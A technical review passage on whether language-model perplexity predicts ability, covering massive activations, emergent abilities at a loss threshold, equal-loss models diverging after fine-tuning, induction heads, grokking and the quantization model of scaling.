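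Massive activations appear to serve as constants that the model stores at unimportant tokens. Setting the four values to zero destroyed LLaMA2-7B's ability to predict text, but replacing them with their averages left its perplexity on Wikipedia articles at 5.47. When the researchers gave a model separate parameters to serve as these constants, it didn't develop massive activations.

Some measures can't distinguish massive activations from outlier features. A massive activation of 2,600 at one token in 4,096 gives its dimension a root mean square of 41, so it would also raise the kurtosis that He and colleagues used. Evidence about massive activations is therefore relevant to outlier features but can't settle questions about them, especially since the two occurred in different dimensions in LLaMA2.

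How massive activations arise may help explain why large values can suddenly reach nearly every layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps produce the huge values. Each later step adds its output to the existing values instead of replacing them, so the huge values persist until a step near the end cancels them by adding values of opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, they enter at the fourth of 64 steps and disappear at the 62nd. A change in a single early step could therefore raise the share of affected layers from zero to about 90%, so a jump in that share needn't reflect a change throughout the network. Nobody has shown that this caused the 2022 shift. Sun and colleagues also suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making the models worse at language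 modelling.

### How massive activations grow during training

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted the growth of massive activations in the Pythia models with the formula

ratio = A × e^(−λx) × ln x + K, with x = γt + t₀

Here the ratio is the largest value in a layer divided by the median, t is the training step, and the other five letters are constants for each layer. The logarithm makes the ratio rise, and the exponential factor can make it fall again. In middle layers the ratio kept rising throughout training, while in many early and late layers it peaked and then declined. Across 188 layers, the mean R² was 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit. This shows that the ratio changed smoothly, but the researchers fitted the constants after seeing the whole curve, so it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the change.

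Weight decay seems to determine when the growth stops. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained small models of about 51 million parameters with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger weight decay made the largest value, m, peak earlier and lower, and without weight decay m didn't peak during the run. The height of the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is now the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halved the peak.

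Their explanation is a balance of two forces. Training pushes m up with a force that weakens as m grows, c/m for some constant c, while weight decay pulls it down with a force proportional to λm. Growth stops when the two are equal:

c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

The researchers chose the form c/m to match the peaks they had measured, so the formula's agreement with those peaks isn't independent evidence. The experiment is still good evidence that weight decay matters, and it is consistent with the results for 6-billion-parameter models, where weak weight decay made rounding more harmful.

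Outlier features also depend on the random seed. In three Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differ only in their seed, the three dimensions with the largest values are 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the standard run, these dimensions were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. McClendon and colleagues found that the number of such dimensions, the layer where they first appear and the token that carries them can also vary with the seed. At best, one could predict that some dimensions will become huge, but not which ones.

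### Has anyone seen the 6.7-billion shift again?

The evidence from newer models is mostly against a general threshold, but no one has repeated the 2022 experiment closely. Ahmadian et al. cite two follow-up studies that confirmed extreme outliers in large models. But their own models, from 410 million to 52 billion parameters, had no outliers under the original criteria. This is the strongest counterexample because they controlled the training.

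Mixture-of-experts models complicate the question because they have two measures of scale. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so the number of parameters used per token is much smaller than the total. The informal rerun that found no shift in Qwen3 also covered seven of these models, with 7 to 117 billion total parameters. The average outlier affected between 30% and 63% of layers, depending on the model. This share tended to rise with total size up to 106 billion parameters, but it was only 33% in the largest model, and it showed no clear trend with the number of parameters used per token. The models came from several developers, and the rerun didn't measure their perplexity, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of either measure of scale.

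Mixture-of-experts models also contain very large activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports a value of 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts per layer. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces massive activations to a handful of experts in the early layers. These experts are in a single layer in Mixtral and in a few layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If so, massive activations may depend more on what a few experts learn than on a model's total size. Neither paper tests whether they spread suddenly as models grow.

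### Trends within one recipe

These results rule out perplexity as a general predictor of outliers. He et al., Park et al. and Vlassis et al. all found models with equal or nearly equal perplexity that differed greatly internally or in how much rounding degraded them. A trend fitted to the Fairseq models would have wrongly predicted outliers in Ahmadian et al.'s models.

A defender of the 2022 proposal could say it was meant only for models trained in the same way. Comparing different recipes at one perplexity doesn't test that version, and the Pythia family gives it some support, since its massive activations grew with model size. But the trend may differ between recipes. Ahmadian et al.'s models with 410 million and 6 billion parameters used the same settings for weight decay, clipping, dropout and number format, yet the number of outlier dimensions by the relative cutoff fell from 55 in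 the smaller model to seven in the larger. Small models can still be useful for forecasting, but only if they are trained with the recipe that the developer will use for the large one.

Keeping a recipe fixed is hard because developers often change some settings with model size. He and colleagues lowered the maximum learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from 0.001 for their model with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.0003 for the one with 7 billion. In their smaller experiments, the same reduction was enough to shrink the outliers. A plot of outliers against size or perplexity would combine the effects of the larger model and the lower learning rate, and a forecaster would need extra runs to separate them.

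## Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

Models with the same perplexity can have very different outlier features. Their abilities could differ too, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. If one token in a thousand belongs to a calculation, a model that predicts those tokens one nat better than another model, and the rest equally well, is much better at arithmetic but has a loss only 0.001 nats lower. The definition of loss therefore doesn't guarantee that models with equal loss have equal abilities, and we need experiments to find out whether they do.

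### The OPT models at equal perplexity

Meta's OPT models are well suited to testing this because Meta trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer, and kept checkpoints along the way. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* compared the checkpoints of six models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. When the researchers plotted average accuracy against perplexity on text held out from the training data, the models' curves largely overlapped.

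The curves for different model sizes no longer matched when performance was plotted against training tokens or compute instead of loss. Larger models did better after the same number of training tokens, but smaller models (except the very smallest) did better after the same amount of compute, because they had trained on far more text.

The researchers also followed the models' predictions of individual tokens. Large models first went through the same changes as small ones, on the same tokens, and then learned things the small ones never learned. The shared changes happened at similar perplexities in models of different sizes.

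The researchers had to construct an exception by generating text from words to which the 125-million-parameter model gave a much higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but odd, such as a story in which the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. The smallest model got better at predicting this text throughout its training, while larger models eventually got worse. Perplexity on this text wasn't closely related to perplexity on ordinary text, so models with equal perplexity on ordinary text are similar but not identical.

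The accuracies that overlap are also averages across tasks. Scores on single tasks fluctuated much more between checkpoints, and all 74 tasks were multiple choice.

### One curve for three model sizes

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese, using 3 trillion tokens for each of the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover six kinds of task, each in both languages: factual questions, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

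On each of the 12 benchmarks, the three models' results fall on the same curve when plotted against training loss, but on most benchmarks they fall on separate curves when plotted against compute.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run can be misleading because the learning rate is still high, and a model usually improves as the rate falls. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, and let each one finish its learning rate schedule. Models of different sizes again fell on the same curve of task performance against loss.

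Published results for two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, follow the same pattern with one exception. During the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that LLaMA's developers had smoothed the published curves, which would distort the early points most, but they could not test this because they had no checkpoints.

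### The threshold at a loss of 2.2

On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, from the beginning of training. The correlation between score and loss was between −0.96 and −0.99, where −1 is a perfect straight line. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. These four are MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exams), GSM8K (a set of word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

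The model with 1.5 billion parameters passed this threshold too, after enough training. The 28 smaller models, some of them with four times as many parameters but none with more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. No single number of parameters separates the models that have these abilities from those that don't. Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. Their formula for the score, adjusted so that guessing earns zero, is

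score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. This describes a kink and not a jump from one score to another.

The scoring is unlikely to have produced the kink on the two exams. Each answer is a single choice among four, so a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which has no cutoff. If models had been slowly moving towards the right answers while their accuracy stayed flat, this probability would have risen. Instead, it also stayed flat and started to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did.

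The flat stretch isn't due to a short test either. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a model that guesses will almost always score within a percentage point of 25%. The format doesn't explain it, since RACE, a reading test, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples, and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues guess that the four late benchmarks are harder, because RACE supplies a passage with the answer in it while MMLU requires knowledge from many fields.

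The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options, did improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task. Suppose the four letters are equally common as answers on an exam, and a model always gives A a probability of 100%. It gets a quarter of the questions right, with an error of 0, and the rest wrong, with an error of 2, so its average error is 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% has an average error of 0.75, half as much, even though neither model's predictions depend on the question. On both exams, the Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

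They make the same objection to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored with the Brier score. They suspect that the published values are divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than giving every option equal probability, and the smooth curves of the smaller models reflect less overconfidence, not more knowledge.

In the OPT study, perplexity on the correct options improved smoothly on nearly all BIG-bench tasks. This seems to conflict with the kink Du and colleagues found, but they found it in measures of how well models tell right options from wrong ones, and in the OPT study perplexity on the wrong options improved too.

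The evidence is weaker for the mathematical problems. Du and colleagues didn't rescore them with a continuous metric, and a model gets credit on GSM8K only if its final answer, after several steps of working, is exactly right. This all-or-nothing scoring could explain some or all of the flat stretch.

### What moves the curve

Du and colleagues kept the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed, but *LLMs on the Line* changed them one at a time, along with model size, input length and optimiser settings, and compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. If a change in training doesn't affect the relation between the two losses, the new checkpoints fall on the same curve as the old ones.

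Model size, input length and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer had little effect, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly.

The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the version of the Pile here leaves out copyrighted text. The text column gives the average loss over five collections, and the answers column gives the average over five benchmarks.

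| Architecture | Training data | Loss on text | Loss on correct answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Llama | Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have the same average loss on text, 3.58, but their losses on benchmark answers differ by 0.74. Switching architectures changes the loss on answers by at most 0.16. The two models trained on the Pile have the lowest perplexity of the six on general text, but they do worse on the answers than the two trained on FineWeb-Edu, which do best.

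Mamba's loss on the correct answers to the ARC Challenge science questions followed the curve as closely as on any other test, but its accuracy never rose above chance. The study is therefore strong evidence that models with equal loss on the same data also have equal loss on benchmark answers, but weaker evidence that they have equal accuracy.

Unusual training might also change how well a model performs at a given loss. One set of published models deviated from the others. These models use the same embedding table to read tokens and to predict them, but the researchers didn't establish whether that was the reason. They also cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the accuracy a model reached at a given perplexity.

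### Comparing tokenizers

The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to one corpus and one tokenizer, as Du and colleagues point out. In the OPT models, performance on breakthrough tasks began to improve at a perplexity of 8, a loss of 2.08. The two losses were computed on different text and tokens, so their closeness means little.

The tokenizer is the easier problem to fix. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, each of them harder, so the loss per token goes up even if the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text removes this effect, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

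bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

Here L is the loss in nats per token and b is the average number of bytes per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.2 with tokens of 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.6 with tokens of 5 bytes. Their perplexities are 9.0 and 13.5, so the first looks much better. But the second is the better predictor, because its bits per byte are lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.79. *LLMs on the Line* used bits per byte to compare tokenizers.

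No such conversion exists for differences in training data. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on one public text, which makes the losses comparable. But the models in the table above were measured on the same five collections, and those trained on different data still had different abilities at the same loss.

### Equal loss from the same data

Lourie and colleagues likewise say that perplexity stops corresponding to capability when the data changes. Two studies found that the correspondence can fail even when the data is identical.

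Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in blanks in artificial text, for which the lowest possible loss could be calculated. Once the models had nearly reached that loss, the researchers measured how well a simple classifier could perform a new task using the models' internal values. In one experiment, the task was to identify the hidden grammatical categories from which the sentences had been built. A model with 235 million parameters and a loss of 3.204 got 89.9% right. A second copy, trained with an extra objective designed to lower accuracy on the new task without affecting the loss, reached almost the same loss, 3.206, but got only 83.1%. A lookup table of the true probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, got 71.2%.

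Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and models continued to improve after their loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues explain all this by flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training keeps moving towards flatter solutions once the loss is at its minimum. In their experiments, flatter models did better. On one artificial dataset, measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew, while accuracy on a new task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

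Du and colleagues reply that real language models are far from their minimum loss, and that they tested models by prompting them, without any further training. The distinction between prompting and further training is fair, because two models that give the same probabilities for every text will also give the same answers to every prompt, however different they are inside. Those internal differences can matter only if someone trains the models further or builds a classifier on their internal values.

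The second study is harder to dismiss because it used real text and no fine-tuning. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed how the optimiser combines information from different kinds of text, such as code and mathematics. A normal optimiser averages the updates computed from each batch. Nexus takes a small step for one batch, computes the next step from the new position, and uses the total movement as the update. This favours parameters that are close to the best setting for each kind of text over parameters that are only a good compromise between them.

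In a simplified model where every loss curve is a parabola, Chen and colleagues showed why this could help:

expected loss on a new task = training loss + (a/K) × σ²

K is the number of kinds of text, a is how steeply the loss curves, and σ² is how far apart the best settings for each kind of text are. Two models can have the same training loss but different values of σ².

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using AdamW alone, and then with Nexus at four strengths. Everything else was the same, including the data. The accuracy is an average over eight benchmarks.

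| Optimiser | Pre-training loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, strength 0.01 | 1.598 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, strength 0.04 | 1.600 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, strength 0.10 | 1.602 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, strength 0.40 | 1.622 | 37.7% |

Among the first three Nexus models, the one with the highest loss has the highest accuracy. The last model has a clearly higher loss than the AdamW model but a slightly better score.

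Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks. At strength 0.10, the GSM8K score rose from 44% to 59%, while the MMLU score rose by about one point and the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by three. The Nexus model still solved over 95% of the GSM8K problems that the AdamW model had solved, so the difference isn't just due to chance changes in which problems each model solved. At 1 billion parameters, the models trained with the two optimisers reached exactly the same loss, 1.826, and the GSM8K score rose by only two points.

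The loss on the GSM8K answers fell by only 0.032 nats per token. If a solution succeeds only when k crucial tokens are all correct, and the loss on each falls by 0.032 nats, accuracy grows by a factor of e^(0.032 × k). With nine such tokens, accuracy would rise from 44% to 59%. So exact-match scoring may have magnified a small difference between the models that did not show up in their pre-training loss.

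These results are consistent with the measurements in *LLMs on the Line*, which varied only common settings and left open whether a new kind of optimiser would behave differently. But they contradict the stronger claim that loss fully determines ability whenever the data are the same.

### After fine-tuning

Before releasing a pre-trained model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They often also apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Both train the model for something other than predicting general text. Du and colleagues note that fine-tuning on instructions can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K, the same benchmarks that had a threshold in pre-training loss.

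Fine-tuning can worsen a model's perplexity. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that the resulting rise in loss depends on the squared distance the parameters move, multiplied by how sharply the loss curves in that direction. This curvature increased with the number of pre-training tokens. Longer pre-training can therefore make a model more easily damaged by later changes, even though it lowers the model's loss. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) makes a similar case against very long pre-training.

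Pre-training loss is also an imperfect guide to which model will be best after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems. The table shows which of the weight decay values they tried was best before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pre-training loss | Best after fine-tuning |
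|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss did not perform best after fine-tuning. The models within each group had the same data, tokenizer, architecture and size, so if lower perplexity meant greater capability, the model with the lowest loss should have performed best.

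Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, found a more extreme failure, in which perplexity predicted performance after fine-tuning worse than chance. They made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters by changing the training objective, data mixture and data filtering, then fine-tuned all 50 and compared every pair. The variant with lower perplexity performed better in only 33% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 38% for questions with supporting documents and 35% for questions without them.

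Perplexity did worse than chance partly because some variants had learned to fill in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. That training is a handicap on a test of next-token prediction but can prepare a model well for fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on missing stretches instead, it picked the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs. The variants differed in training objective and data, so nobody would expect the correspondence between loss and ability to hold across them. But developers face the same kind of comparison when they choose between training recipes.

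Loss remains useful if it is measured on the right text. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuning runs that shared a model, dataset and recipe, using the loss on held-out examples from the fine-tuning data. Runs with lower loss tended to produce better answers, though the rank correlation between loss and answer quality ranged from weak (−0.38) to strong (−0.88).

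Han et al. and Zeng et al. tested only fine-tuning on examples. There is even less reason to expect a link between loss and ability after reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on the quality of the model's outputs, not on how well the model predicts existing text.

### When perplexity is the better measure of scale

Perplexity is a better measure of scale than parameter count for models trained on different amounts of the same text, provided they share a tokenizer and a conventional training method and have not been fine-tuned. The checkpoints of OPT and of Du and colleagues' models meet these conditions, and parameter count alone is a poor predictor of their ability. If the models have all been trained on the same amount of text, perplexity and parameter count rank them in the same order.

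Differences in loss smaller than about 0.04 nats also can't reliably rank the abilities of models trained with different optimisers, even if everything else about the models is the same. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, replacing AdamW with Muon lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.029 nats and raised its average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. At that rate, the 3.2-point gain with Nexus should have required a drop of about 0.04 nats, ten times the actual drop. According to the scaling law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model of that size trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 1.7 times as many parameters to lower its loss by 0.04 nats.

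Perplexity is least reliable as a guide to ability when models were trained on different data. Parameter count doesn't solve this problem, since the models in the table from *LLMs on the Line* are nearly the same size. The only dependable way to compare those models, or any fine-tuned models, is to test the ability itself.

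## How can loss fall smoothly if skills are learned in jumps?

Comparing models of different sizes always leaves gaps between the sizes, but within a single training run, researchers can save checkpoints as often as they like. These checkpoints show that the loss on general text can fall smoothly while particular skills appear within a short stretch of training. This can happen because most skills affect only a few of the tokens that the loss averages over.

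### Induction heads

One of these skills is continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. If the text contains the tokens A B and later A again, a good prediction is B. With this rule, a model can complete an unfamiliar name the second time it comes up.

Two attention heads in different layers carry out the rule together. For each token, the earlier head adds information about the previous token to the token's list of numbers, so B's list records that B followed A. When the model reaches the second A, the later head attends to B, because B's list records A as the previous token, and makes B more probable as the next token. Researchers call the later head an induction head. A standard one-layer transformer can't have one, because the later head needs the earlier head's output.

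Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model benefits from context, they subtracted its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct token was at first at most 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50, and later about 49% higher. Induction heads formed during the same window, which for large models is 1% to 2% of training.

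All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this change, because the measure is a difference between two losses. The overall loss curve even has a small bump at this point, because much text repeats itself. Olsson and colleagues expect the bump from learning a skill like arithmetic to be "microscopic".

Some predictions got worse after the change. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". The model predicted "Dursley" again and gave "Potter" a lower probability than it had before the change.

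Two experiments suggest that the induction heads caused the improvement. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer so that a head could search for a token by the token before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then gained the benefit from context that they had lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier. In the second, they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, and almost all of the benefit disappeared. The evidence for the largest models is weaker because it comes from one run per model, with about 15 checkpoints and no heads removed. Something else that formed during the same period of training could have contributed.

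An abrupt change can also consist of gradual ones. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task that requires induction. The loss dropped suddenly to near zero as the induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. But many of the individual heads developed gradually, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work. The heads' contributions largely added together, and their total produced the sudden drop.

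### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for what determines the timing. They recorded when induction heads formed in 35 models and fitted a formula:

updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, the number of passages the training program processes before each parameter update, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each passage. For passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates with a batch of 16 and 1,300 with a batch of 128. The larger batch needs more text in total, 170 million tokens instead of 46 million.

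Model size had no significant effect on when the change occurred (p = 0.966). A moderate effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in parameters runs from 26% earlier to 33% later. The models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 140, though Aoyama and colleagues describe this as three orders of magnitude. All the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from Pythia models with the same batch and context size.

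The formula's predictions, converted into tokens, have a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy, because the predicted and observed values both contain the factor B × C and would be correlated even if the formula predicted the updates badly. In cross-validation, which is a fairer test, the formula usually explained 80% to 90% of the variation on models left out of the fit.

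For induction heads to form, copying must also help predict the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token A reappears after an earlier pair A B, and how often B then follows again. When 10% of tokens were such reappearances, induction heads formed if B followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time. When B followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however common the reappearances were.

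Models acquire this skill abruptly during training, but it isn't an emergent ability in the 2022 sense, because small models have it too. Small and large models trained with the same settings acquire it at about the same point in training.

Another sudden change happens at about this time in Pythia-1.4B. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) used two numbers to describe how each layer represents a document. The first is the distance between the document's average token vector and those of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is the number of directions in which the document's token vectors vary. On a graph of these two numbers, the deeper layers of eight fully trained models all fall in the same small region.

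For Pythia-1.4B, almost none of the deep-layer results were in that region at step 256, but at step 512 the vast majority were. A second measure, which tracks how much each layer's movement across the graph continues the previous layer's, dropped to near zero over the same interval. A third measure, the rate at which the paths of different documents draw together, became positive without a jump.

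The region's boundary acts as a cutoff, so it could have caused the jump in the share of results. The second measure has no cutoff, so it is better evidence. The third measure doesn't jump, but that isn't strong evidence of smoothness, because Song and colleagues estimated it from groups of checkpoints, which would blur a jump.

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula for induction heads gives 391 updates, which is in the middle of the interval from 256 to 512. Pythia-1.4B wasn't among the 35 models, but six other Pythia models were. The calculation is new, and the match in timing doesn't show that induction heads caused the jump, because Song and colleagues didn't track them.

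### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found two abrupt changes in a row while training BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They tracked how well its attention heads picked out grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect "nests" to "ugly" and another might connect it to "builds". They also tested whether the model preferred a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one.

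The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this drop, the heads suddenly began to follow grammatical relations. The model's scores on the sentence pairs rose sharply only after that, while the loss was still falling. The order was the same in all three runs.

To locate each change, the researchers looked for the step t at which a measure f speeds up most:

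[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps, such as 5,000. Even a smooth curve has a point where this quantity is largest, so the formula shows when a change happened but not that it was abrupt. The better evidence is that the changes remained sharp under continuous metrics, and also when the researchers plotted them against the overall size of the model's parameters instead of training steps.

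They then added a penalty to the loss whenever a head attended to a grammatically related word. A model trained with this penalty throughout never developed the more complex grammatical skills. With a reward instead of a penalty, the model improved faster at first but ended up worse. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps than ordinary training did, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the grammatical heads are necessary for these skills but compete with other useful strategies early in training.

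A skill that depends on another can appear late and suddenly even though its prerequisite was measurable earlier. Chen and colleagues compare this with a BIG-bench task that involves finding a checkmate move in chess. Only large models could find the checkmate, but smaller ones had been getting steadily better at making legal moves.

### Number representations that grow smoothly

Other internal structures develop without a jump. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. They trained a simple classifier to read a number's remainder after division from the model's list for that number. The remainder after dividing by 2 shows whether the number is even, and the remainder after dividing by 10 is its last digit.

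In a transformer with 300 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, the classifier eventually scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The scores and the strength of the repeating patterns in the number lists rose smoothly throughout training. The model had many sources of information about numbers, including the words around them and other numbers nearby, and removing these sources one at a time lowered the score gradually.

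The result was different when Fu and colleagues trained models of the same design only on addition problems in which each number fits in a single token. There are about 500,000 such problems, so each one came up roughly a thousand times in training. Of the two models trained with AdamW, one suddenly learned to solve problems that weren't in its training data, and the other never did. Whether a model learns about numbers gradually or abruptly therefore depends on the training data as well as the subject.

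### Hidden progress

The sudden success in the addition experiment is an example of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then starts to get the new ones right after a long plateau. If you look only at the test scores, nothing seems to happen during the plateau.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined the inner workings of such a network. It was trained to do addition with a fixed modulus, in which the sum wraps round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for instance, 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers found that the trained network solved this with trigonometric identities, and they could then measure how much of this method was already in place at earlier checkpoints.

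According to Barez and colleagues, the general method grew gradually during the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped when the general method was complete and began to dominate, and the memorising parts then faded. A quantity that rises continuously like this before the behaviour changes is called a progress measure.

Later work explained the switch as a competition between the two methods. Weight decay favours the method that produces the right answers with smaller parameters, which is the general method when the training set is large enough. The researchers correctly predicted from this theory that a network that had grokked would go back to failing on new examples if training continued on a much smaller set. Nobody had yet observed this, so the result is unusually good support for an explanation of a sudden change.

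Unlike ordinary pre-training, however, grokking experiments use small datasets, many passes over the same examples and often strong weight decay, and Barez and colleagues caution that the quantitative conclusions may not carry over. A language model that sees most of its text only once has less opportunity to memorise it before finding a general rule. Hidden progress also seems to occur in other settings. Besides the grammatical heads in BERT, the survey describes models in which the attention patterns for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before factual knowledge improved rapidly.

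Researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism before they can define a progress measure for it. They can then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints, or to a new model that they expect to develop the same mechanism.

### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) explains how abrupt learning could produce a smooth loss curve. In this account, a model learns separate units of skill, called quanta, each of them abruptly. Some quanta are useful for a large share of tokens and others for very few, and how often they are useful follows a power law. The model learns the most commonly useful ones first.

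Suppose, for example, that each token requires exactly one skill, and that skill number k is needed for a fraction 1/(k × (k + 1)) of all tokens. These fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. The loss on a token is 1 nat if the model lacks the required skill and 0 if it has it. The model learns a skill after seeing 1,000 tokens that require it. Once it has learned the first n skills, its average loss per token is 1/(n + 1) nats.

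| Skill | Share of tokens that need it | Training tokens before the model learns it | Loss afterwards (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2,000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 6,000 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 12,000 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.91% | 110,000 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 0.11% | 930,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.0099% | 10.1 million | 0.0099 |

The loss curve is a staircase, but only the first few steps are large enough to see. They show up as bumps, as the formation of induction heads does in real models. Learning skill 100 lowers the loss by only 0.0001 nats, but on a test made up entirely of tokens that need skill 100, the loss stays at 1 nat for the first 10.1 million training tokens and then drops to zero.

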